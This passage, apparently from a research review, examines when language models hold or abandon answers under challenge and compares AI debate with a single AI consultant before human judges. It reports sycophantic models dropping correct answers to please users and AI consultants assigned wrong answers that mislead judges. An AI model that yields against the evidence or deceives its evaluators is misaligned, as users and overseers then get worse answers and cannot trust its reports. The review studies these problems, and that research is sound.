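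The warning's protection might not last. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions straight after the conversation. If the sleeper effect applies, people could forget the warning sooner than the arguments.

Believing that a partner is an AI may change how people argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed to be either an AI or a person. A language model wrote all of the partner's replies in both cases. People argued less with the supposed AI and were persuaded more by it, apparently because they thought its position was fixed and saw no point in trying to change it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite other work in which people were persuaded about equally whether they believed their partner was an AI or a person, so the finding may not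 hold for every topic.

If this holds, an AI's persistence works quite differently from a human minority's. It would increase the AI's influence by discouraging people from defending their own view. It would not make them reconsider the issue, because they expect an AI not to give way.

### Dissent from one's own party

Expectations matter in another sense when an AI speaks as a member of a political party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans write down their position on an issue they cared about. Each then talked with a chatbot that claimed to support one party and either shared the participant's position or opposed it. A Democrat who disliked the government's tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that also disliked them, or a Democratic one that defended them.

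The researchers compared these unexpected partners with a partner from the participant's own party who agreed with them. A disagreeing partner from the same party narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties by about 7%, mainly because participants felt colder towards their own party. An agreeing partner from the other party narrowed it by about 11%, mainly because participants felt warmer towards that party. Neither changed participants' positions on the issue.

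That combination has a fairly superficial resemblance to the leniency contract, in which a dissenter from within the group changes people's related attitudes but not their opinions on the issue itself. A Democratic chatbot that defends tariffs is weak but direct evidence of what Democrats think, so people could revise their view of the party without any hidden link between attitudes.

The effects also faded. When 1,627 participants answered a seemingly unrelated survey at least four weeks later, only one difference remained. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from them on the issue. They may simply have remembered the disagreement.

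### An experiment that would isolate consistency

None of these experiments compared an AI that stood firm with one that gave the same arguments but wavered. Frantzi and colleagues came closest, because their model kept a stance without being told to persuade, but they had no wavering version. Adapting the design in which the colour that actors named depended on the brightness of the slide would fill this gap.

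In the proposed experiment, an AI defends an answer to a factual question in six messages, all written in advance. Four contain arguments for its answer, and two contain fair objections to it. Each message ends with a sentence giving the AI's current view, and only the placing of those sentences differs:

1. **Steady.** The AI supports its answer in all six messages.
2. **Responsive.** The AI leans the other way after each of the two objections and supports its answer after the four arguments.
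3. **Erratic.** The AI leans the other way after two of its own supporting arguments and supports its answer in the other four messages, including those with the objections.
4. **Control.** The AI discusses an unrelated subject.

The last message always contains an argument for the AI's answer and a sentence supporting it. The responsive and erratic versions then use the same sentences the same number of times, so any difference in their effects must come from whether people can see a reason for the changes. Comparing the steady and responsive versions shows whether standing firm against a good objection helps the AI persuade people. Participants can reply, but the AI may only acknowledge them briefly, because free replies from it would bring in new arguments. This makes the conversation less natural, as Nemeth's scripted messages did.

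The AI defends the right answer for half the participants and the wrong one for the other half, so the experiment can show whether its consistency makes people more accurate or only more likely to agree. The questions should be harmless and every claim true, because correcting participants immediately would ruin the follow-up.

Participants answer in private before the conversation, straight after it, one week later and two months later. Each time, they also rate their confidence in their answer and answer a related question that the AI never mentions. The researchers should choose the related question with a separate survey, as Alvaro and Crano did. The later surveys should appear to be a different study. Half of the returning participants should see a reminder that an AI made the case, which would help distinguish re-examining the case from forgetting its source. Participants should also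 rate how firm the AI seemed and say whether they think they could have changed its mind, because Tomaino's results suggest that people may assume firmness whatever the AI does.

The follow-up determines how many people the experiment needs. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is about what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups. Each group then needs about

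*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / *d*²

people. A 5-point difference straight after the conversation takes about 390 people per group. A 2-point difference, roughly the size of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found months later, takes about 2,450. If first and later ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating cuts this to about 1,250. With four people in five returning after two months, the four groups need around 6,250 recruits in total. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than that.

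If the steady AI has the most influence right after the conversation, but its lead disappears within two months, people are briefly taking its firmness as a sign of credibility. A lead that appears mainly on the related question, or that grows by the second follow-up even among people reminded of the source, would be much better evidence that an AI can influence people as a human minority does. If all three versions do equally well, the influence comes from the arguments themselves.

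## When language models hold an answer and when they give way

An experiment like that would measure how much weight people give to an AI's firmness. How much they should give it depends mainly on how the AI responds when someone challenges its wrong answers.

### What holding firm is worth

Suppose a person responds to a model's answer with "I don't think that's right" and gives no reason. If the model keeps its answer, the odds that it is right change as they did for the human dissenter earlier. They are multiplied by

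P(holds | right) / P(holds | wrong),

which we can call the hold ratio. It comes from writing Bayes' rule once for a right answer and once for a wrong one, then dividing the first by the second, which cancels the overall chance that the model holds. A model that keeps 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones has a hold ratio of 1.5. Someone who gave its answer a 50% chance should raise that to 60% if the model holds. If the model gives way, the relevant ratio is 10% to 40%, and the chance that its first answer was right falls to 20%. For this model, giving way is stronger evidence than holding firm.

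Firmness alone does not raise a model's hold ratio. A model that keeps 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones gives way easily, but its hold ratio is 3, so it deserves more credit than the steadier model on the rare occasions when it holds. A model that never gives way has a ratio of 1, as does an AI defending an assigned position, because it will hold whether the position is right or wrong.

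If the first model kept its answer through three independent challenges, the ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the 50% chance that it is right would rise to 77%. But repeated challenges to one model aren't independent. In the extreme case, the model never gives up 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, however often anyone objects. Then only the first challenge adds information, and the chance stays at 60% after the second and third.

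In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a result close to this extreme in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model was still wrong on 81 trivia questions after one request to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected only two of these errors, and starting a new conversation corrected none. If the other 79 answers stayed the same, all the later requests together have a hold ratio of at most 81/79, or 1.03. An objection might have corrected more errors than Tran's gentler request. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a new chat as a second opinion.

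Letting the model abstain was more revealing. When Tran gave it that option, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the answers that had stayed right, so it was about six times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. That ratio is based on about five wrong answers that the model kept, and the model also abandoned most of its right ones, but the result suggests that some challenges are much better than others at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

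### Too attached and too easily moved

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that the same model could be both too stubborn and too yielding. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them advice from a fictional second model, along with its supposed accuracy. In some trials they hid the model's first answer from it. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, rather than from its own statements about how confident it was.

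Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing that answer also raised its confidence without adding any new information. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while supporting advice had roughly the right weight. Whenever its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma switched more often than not in response to advice that was 50% accurate, even though such advice is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question and should change nothing.

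The two errors can partly cancel, so a model can look fairly well balanced while making both. Against opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer averaged 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden but only 0.09 too high when it was visible.

On a very easy task, a model's firmness was a sign that its answer was right. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own right answers, so it was about 3.6 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one (its hold ratio).

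Asking a model how sure it is may not help much in judging whether its answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. If so, someone who is swayed both by a model holding firm and by its saying it is 95% sure may be counting the same evidence twice.

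### Confidence that rises on both sides

When language models debate each other, their confidence can grow even as objections accumulate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two bets should add up to about 100.

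The models' average bet on winning was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75 or higher. When models debated copies of themselves, the average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

The timing may explain part of this. The models spoke simultaneously, so each placed its bet after writing a speech that its opponent hadn't answered, and without seeing the opponent's latest speech. But each knew that the other was also about to speak, so the timing doesn't justify two bets of 83. The bets were also about winning, not being right, and the models, which date from early 2025 or before, were assigned their sides. On factual questions too, confidence that rises equally for the right and the wrong side has a ratio of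 1, just like firmness under orders.

### Right and wrong answers under challenge

To calculate a hold ratio, researchers have to send the same challenge after both right and wrong answers. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) did this with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and four models released in 2025. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Challenge | Right answers kept | Wrong answers still wrong | Hold ratio, at least |
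|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 98.8% | 77.4% | 1.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 91.7% | 64.5% | 1.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 93.1% | 85.5% | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 29.0% | 84.1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 45.9% | 91.0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 77.4% | 83.6% | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 91.8% | 90.6% | 1.01 |
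| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 80.8% | 85.8% | 0.94 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that holding firm is a sign of error. These figures don't establish that for any model, because they count an answer as "still wrong" even if the model switched to a different wrong answer. GPT-5.2's ratio under "Are you sure?" would exceed 1 if 31 of its 61 still-wrong answers were such switches, which is quite possible for a model that dropped more than half of its right answers. Holding firm is most clearly a sign of being right for Gemini 3 Pro. It started with 84.5% of its answers right, and at least 89% of the answers it kept after "You are wrong!" were right, though this comparison includes only 31 wrong answers.

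Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answers when users expressed doubt but gave them up when users contradicted it, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same kind of inconsistency across eleven newer or comparable models. A model's rank by how far a user's opposing opinion moved it barely predicted how far a bare objection would move it. A hold ratio therefore applies only to the model, type of question and wording used to measure it, and needs checking before it is applied to others.

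The length allowed for a model's reply also affects whether it keeps its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. With replies of at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, a hold ratio of at least 1.04. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, a ratio of at least 1.52, so it kept its answers less often, but keeping one was a better sign that the answer was right.

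Whether a challenge improves the model's accuracy is a separate question. If the model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the gain was 5.7 points. OLMo 2 7B lost 1.2 points on a set of science questions, a loss small enough to be chance, although its hold ratio there was at least 1.38. A person who simply accepts a model's last answer may gain nothing from challenging it, while one who uses the challenge to test the first answer still learns something.

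Huang and Zhang also found that reworking the problem separates a useful response to pressure from a deferential one. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually worked through the problem again when challenged. It changed wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated an opposing opinion and by 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not rework the problem. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it changed right answers more often than wrong ones, and 98% of its replies without visible working switched to the user's side.

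Visible working doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, either. When the researchers planted a derivation containing an error as Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model corrected the error in 57% of replies to one objection and 38% of replies to another. It rarely abandoned a correct derivation, so its firmness was still some evidence that the answer was right, but having a written argument had led it to keep some mistakes.

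### Arguments, longer conversations and compliance

A bare objection is an easy challenge in one respect, because it contains no argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after the models had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session made it give way more often. The experiment included only right answers, so it can't provide a hold ratio. It does show that being able to withstand "Are you sure?" gives a model little protection against a plausible argument for a false answer.

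Tests of longer conversations mix pressure with information. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over ten turns. In their scoring example, a user wants help with a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of intent. A model fails if it starts calling the delay deliberate just because the user insists. On average, the models gave up a supported position under pressure in a third of the scenarios designed to make them do so. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut this to 5%, but also made the models more likely to ignore what users had said about their feelings.

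Every model in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests updated when it received good evidence. This is weaker evidence against stubbornness than it seems, because most of the scenarios were built to provoke agreement, and the user usually wanted the model to change its answer. A test of stubbornness would need more cases in which the evidence went against both the user's wishes and the model's first answer.

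When models give way, it sometimes resembles compliance. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose written reasoning stayed correct through eight hostile turns while their final answer became wrong. In such cases, a reader could still find the dissent in the reasoning. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that also process images, found that reasoning and answer usually gave way together. The gap between them averaged 1.4 percentage points after one turn and 0.8 after several.

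*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) looks for compliance without relying on written reasoning. A model that treats an objection as evidence should give up loosely held answers more readily than firm ones. Qwen2.5 did, but several other models followed the user about equally in both cases. Their giving way had little to do with evidence, which makes it compliance, though only in a behavioural sense because nobody observed a private belief.

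### Training a model to move for the right reasons

Training a model against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, can easily produce one that ignores users. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion rejected good corrections, while those trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct suggestions. The paper's method, which rewards better reasoning, raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%.

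Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested balanced training more severely in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same message and makes the better one more likely. In one set of examples, the better reply kept a right answer when the user objected, and in the other, it corrected a wrong answer after the model read a reference note.

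Training on the first set alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's yielding on fact-checking questions by 33 percentage points, but also cut its use of evidence by around 50 points. Training on both sets made the loss in evidence use smaller but did not eliminate it. Across four small models and four types of question, resistance to pressure and use of evidence did not both improve in 7 of 16 cases. Three of those seven involved Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well.

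The conflict extends beyond small models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted a suggested answer from a user and from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned models only about users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

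Shapira and colleagues think that deferring to users and learning from new information partly rely on the same mechanisms. When they removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became somewhat less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Lee found an extreme case of this after steering Qwen3-4B's internal activity towards keeping its answer. With no room to reason, the model never abandoned a right answer, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its hold ratio dropped from at least 1.09 to about 1.02, so the fact that it kept an answer became almost worthless as evidence that the answer was right.

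Ma and colleagues sent objections after right answers and evidence after wrong ones, but a user who doesn't know whether the model is right sends the same message in both cases. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its answer when given text that contradicts it, but the text is false by design, so a "stubborn" model might be keeping a correct answer. Neither study's measure of balance yields a hold ratio, but researchers could get one by adding the same objection, and the same notes of varying quality, after both right and wrong answers.

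### How readily should a model give way?

The case for firmness is strongest when the user is wrong. People object mainly when they disagree, so a model that yields easily withdraws its dissent just when it could help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 of its 131 right answers when told it was wrong. Those users would have ended up with a wrong answer in place of a right one and, quite possibly, more confidence in their own judgment.

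As models improve, accuracy alone gives developers more reason to make them hold their answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, challenging it raises accuracy only if it is more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. A developer who couldn't achieve that would get higher average accuracy by making the model never yield.

The objection is that such a model would keep its mistakes, and users could no longer learn anything from its persistence, though it might still impress them, since the slide experiments suggest that people read consistency as certainty. For a model that is right 95% of the time, users would lose little information, because even a hold ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance that its answer is right to only 96.6%. But a model with a high average can still be close to guessing on many questions, and the same ratio matters much more there.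 Huang and Zhang found that models already give way far more often on questions where their own answers vary, although they sometimes give way on apparently settled questions too.

A model should resist pressure but stay open to reasons, and the less certain it is, the weaker the reason it should need to change its answer. If a user objects without giving a reason, the model should check its work and change its answer only if it finds a problem. Training doesn't yet reliably produce this combination, so developers still have to choose whether to risk models that yield too easily or models that are too stubborn. When users can check an answer themselves, yielding too easily seems worse, because they can catch a mistake the model sticks to but may never see a correct answer it has withdrawn. When they can't check, a model that holds firm whether or not it is right is more dangerous.

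### Stating what would change the answer

A model that holds its position could also state what would change it, which would give users something to check besides how often the model repeats itself. If asked, the air-conditioning AI might have named the discovery of viral RNA inside ventilation systems, which it had already conceded. Asking would also expose some positions that no evidence could change, because an honest AI with an assigned position would have to reply that nothing would change its answer.

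Tran's experiments give the proposal some indirect support. Small models rarely corrected a persistent error when a user merely asked again. They corrected 67% to 76% of such errors when given a retrieved sentence containing the right answer, but at most 16% when the sentence lacked it. A message's content mattered much more than its tone, so a condition about content could at least describe a real influence on the model.

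But a stated condition is only useful if it predicts what the model does. In Tran's tests, sentences without the right answer also led models to abandon up to 70% of their right answers, and no sensible list of conditions would include reading an irrelevant sentence. A model could also state a condition that nobody could meet, which would make its firmness look reasonable but no more informative.

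None of these experiments asked models in advance what would change their answers. A direct test could use questions that a model answers correctly about half the time. The model would first give its answer and name one finding that would change it. Researchers would then supply either a passage that reports that finding or an equally long passage on the same subject that doesn't, and record whether the answer changes. The findings would be genuine. A second group of models would answer without naming a finding, to test whether naming one affects behaviour.

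If a model changes its answer in 80% of cases when its stated condition for doing so holds and 20% when it doesn't, the condition is a fairly good guide to its behaviour. If the rates are 50% and 45%, the condition barely predicts what the model will do. Even a model that always followed its stated condition would be no more likely to be right, because the condition could be a bad one. The researchers would also have to check whether true findings meet the stated conditions more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. If they do, a user who looks for such a finding and doesn't find one has some evidence for the answer, which the model's persistence could not provide.

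## One AI adviser against two AI debaters, with human judges

A user who wants to check a model's answer usually has to look for evidence against it without help. In a debate, a second AI looks for that evidence. Experiments that compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one AI, measure how much difference the second AI makes to human judges.

Consultancy is the closest existing test of a lone AI that consistently argues against a person's view, but comparing it with debate measures the effect of adding an opponent, not the effect of consistency. Researchers also assign the consultant's answer without regard to the judge's opinion, so the consultant disagrees with only about half of the judges. The judges aren't told what most people believe either, so they may never see the consultant as holding a minority view.

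### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with strong beliefs. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. How often judges changed their minds in each direction is more revealing. The table shows these counts, calculated from the paper's percentages. It counts sessions rather than judges because most judges took part in several.

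| What the judge faced | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Consultant defending the right answer | 14 of 135 (10%) | 62 of 83 (75%) |
| Consultant defending the wrong answer | 71 of 140 (51%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of mistaken judges. Debate did better only because it misled fewer of the judges who started out right. This difference was largest among judges with mainstream beliefs, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. They went from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions in both formats.

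Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. This is weak evidence that people who trust science are easier for a well-referenced AI to mislead, because when Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage depended on a judge's beliefs, the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

Among judges who started with the right answer, a lone consultant most often misled those who were unsure. Of those who started with a confidence of 40 or less out of 100, 41% ended up wrong after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate. Of those who started above 70, the figures were 27% and 13%.

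Consultancy also left judges too sure of themselves. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so if we read their confidence ratings as probabilities, the consultancy judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

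### What a judge's change of mind is worth

Suppose a judge starts out disagreeing with a consultant and then comes round to its answer. How strongly does the switch suggest that the consultant was right? In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, an opposing consultant converted 74.7% of mistaken judges when it was right and 50.7% of correct judges when it was wrong. The ratio is

74.7% / 50.7% ≈ 1.5.

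If an opposing consultant had an even chance of being right, learning that the judge switched to its answer raises that chance to only 60%. In the experiment, the consultant's chance was lower than even because judges' initial answers were more often right than wrong. Of the 133 judges who switched to an opposing consultant's answer, 62 moved to the right answer and 71 to the wrong one. A developer who rewarded the AI for each judge it persuaded to switch would have rewarded more errors than corrections.

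Judges who kept their answer against an opposing consultant were more reliable, with 69 of the 90 (77%) answering correctly.

Judges' changes of mind were also a better guide to the correct answer after a debate. Judges who were initially wrong switched about three times as often as those who were initially right, and 74 of the 117 switches were corrections. Switching was still far from a reliable sign, since the other 43 switches, more than a third, were to the wrong answer.

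### Technologies the judges knew little about

Rahman and colleagues ran their sessions on COVID-19, which people had already argued about for years. Carro and colleagues instead chose topics of which most people have only a vague impression, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and gave each judge a single session so that one debate couldn't affect how a judge approached the next.

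Among 92 judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The pattern of switches resembles the one for COVID-19. Of the judges who started out right, 4 of 38 switched to the wrong answer after debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. Of those who started out wrong, 19 of 54 switched to the right answer after debate and 16 of 39 after consultancy, again a similar rate. In both experiments, which used different models, topics and judges, an opponent mainly protected people who were already right.

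The evidence for the rise in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the difference in who was misled. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more errors to correct. A group that scores below 50% on two-option questions also tends to score higher when it answers again, even if some of its members are only guessing. At the end, 53 of 92 debate judges (58%) and 39 of 80 consultancy judges (49%) were right, and that gap could be due to chance.

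Judges' confidence rose by 10 points with debate, from 58 to 68, and by 16 points with consultancy, from 57 to 73. The consultancy judges, who talked to a single AI, gained more confidence but no accuracy. An unwavering adviser might well have this effect by seeming certain, but so could three rounds of one-sided argument.

### A question the debate did not cover

Carro and colleagues gave another 89 judges a debate on one question and then asked them a different question about the same technology. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring indirect change. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The second figure was not significantly different from guessing, with a likely range of 49% to 67%.

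Judges did about as well on the related question as other judges did on the question debated, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But that comparison is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the benefit could have carried over fully or hardly at all. The gain seemed to come from judges who had started with a false general belief about the technology. They got 31% of the first questions right and 48% of the related ones, while the others stayed slightly above 70%.

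Even a clear result would not have shown the kind of indirect change that minorities produce. In Alvaro and Crano's experiments, a message about gay soldiers shifted opinions on gun control, a topic few people would have connected to it. Here the connection was plain. In the supersonic aircraft example, a judge who learns that Concorde carried passengers in the 1970s can infer that the later accident probably involved a commercial flight. That inference doesn't depend on any reluctance to side with a dissenter. The judges had also heard two AIs disagree with each other rather than one AI disagree with them, and no group answered a related question after a consultancy.

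### Earlier experiments with a hidden story

In the first experiments to find that debate helped human judges, the judges started with no opinion to defend. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story they were asked about, and at the start of 91% of debates they put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55%. When people did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which have a single adviser. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

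GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in that experiment. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because they could catch it in a clumsy lie and infer the right answer. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. The judges also took turns as debaters and consultants, so they knew that a consultant's answer was assigned and that defending it firmly wasn't evidence that it was right, but the consultant's arguments could still mislead them.

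Debate soon regained its lead when AI persuaders improved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

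| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy before or without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63% (debate), 61% (consultancy) | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

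Debate leads by roughly ten points in every row but one. Khan and colleagues also ruled out two mundane explanations for the gap. They limited every transcript to 900 words, so debate judges did not read more. They also ran each procedure in two forms, one where the judge could question the AI and one where the judge only read a finished transcript. Debate beat consultancy in both forms, so it is less worrying that Carro and colleagues' debate judges only read while their consultancy judges asked questions.

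The final accuracies differ much more between experiments than the gaps do. One reason may be the verified quotations in the hidden-story experiments. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on these quotations, because without them a debater could invent a rival version of the story. In their debates, 94% of judges who finished at least 75% confident were right, compared with 74% in Carro and colleagues' experiments, which had no verified quotations.

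### An adviser that is usually right

Real assistants are right more often than these consultants, and believing them is often sensible. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people knew the AI was usually, but not always, right.

In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then revised their probabilities. The model had answered three of the four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the chat.

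Those who had not seen both arguments multiplied the odds on the model's answer by about 5 on average. Those who had seen them multiplied the odds by about 2.9. On a question with two possible answers, the word of an adviser that is right three times in four should multiply the odds by

0.75 / 0.25 = 3,

so seeing both arguments brought the average shift close to what the AI's record deserved. It did not make people more accurate overall (73% against 69%, a difference that could be chance), and neither group beat the model's own 75%. It did help on the questions the model had got wrong. This fits the pattern in the other experiments, where an opposing case mostly limited the harm from a wrong adviser. But the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and the model sometimes argued for the right answer during the chat after getting the question wrong earlier.

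The second experiment tested what happens when people do their own research. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also had a checklist written by GPT-4, which did not help. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second batch of participants, who were offered a $15 bonus per correct answer.

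Moscovici thought that persistent dissent works by making people look at the subject again. These participants looked again for 20 minutes at a time, with money at stake, and many became more confident in a wrong answer. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. However, the questions were hard and the wrong answers plausible, so a search might have turned up apparent support for them even if no AI had suggested them first. A group of ten people who searched without any AI answer got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Comparing that group's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers with the other participants' confidence would help to distinguish the two explanations, though ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

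### Cancelled certainty or missing facts

An opponent protects people who are right, perhaps by cancelling the impression of certainty that a lone adviser gives. In a debate, every judge hears at least one AI agree with their initial answer. Asch found that a single ally was enough to reduce conformity, even though the ally only gave a different answer and offered no reasons. Alternatively, the opponent might supply facts that the lone adviser left out.

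The two explanations predict different results. If an opponent only makes the other side look less certain, judges should become more cautious about changing their minds, whether or not changing them would be right. If the opponent supplies facts, judges should get better at telling good cases from bad ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates caution from this ability. It assumes that judges switch when the case against their answer feels strong enough, that the felt strength varies along a bell curve, and that the curve sits higher when the case is correct. The distance between the curves for correct and incorrect cases is

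*d*′ = *z*(share of mistaken judges who switch) − *z*(share of correct judges who switch),

where *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. For Rahman and colleagues' opposing consultants, *d*′ is 0.67 − 0.02 = 0.65. For their debates it is −0.13 − (−1.03) = 0.90. Carro and colleagues' debates give almost the same figure, 0.87.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, an opposing consultant misled 51% of the judges who started out right, while debate misled 15%. If debate had only made judges more cautious, *d*′ would have stayed at 0.65, and a debate that corrected 45% of mistaken judges would have misled about 22% of correct ones. On these assumptions, caution alone could explain most of the fall from 51% to 15%, and the remaining 7 points or so are few enough to be chance. Caution was also enough to improve accuracy in this experiment, because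 most judges started out right. It would have helped less in a group that was mostly wrong.

Research on trials more directly supports the cancelling of certainty. In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, Levett and Kovera had mock jurors read a trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's methods. Some transcripts also included an expert for the prosecution, who in one version criticised those methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no more alert to its flaws. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of this research, attributes the effect to opposing experts making jurors think that experts are hired guns and that scientists disagree about the matter. When debaters are assigned their positions, judges have good reason to see them as hired guns too.

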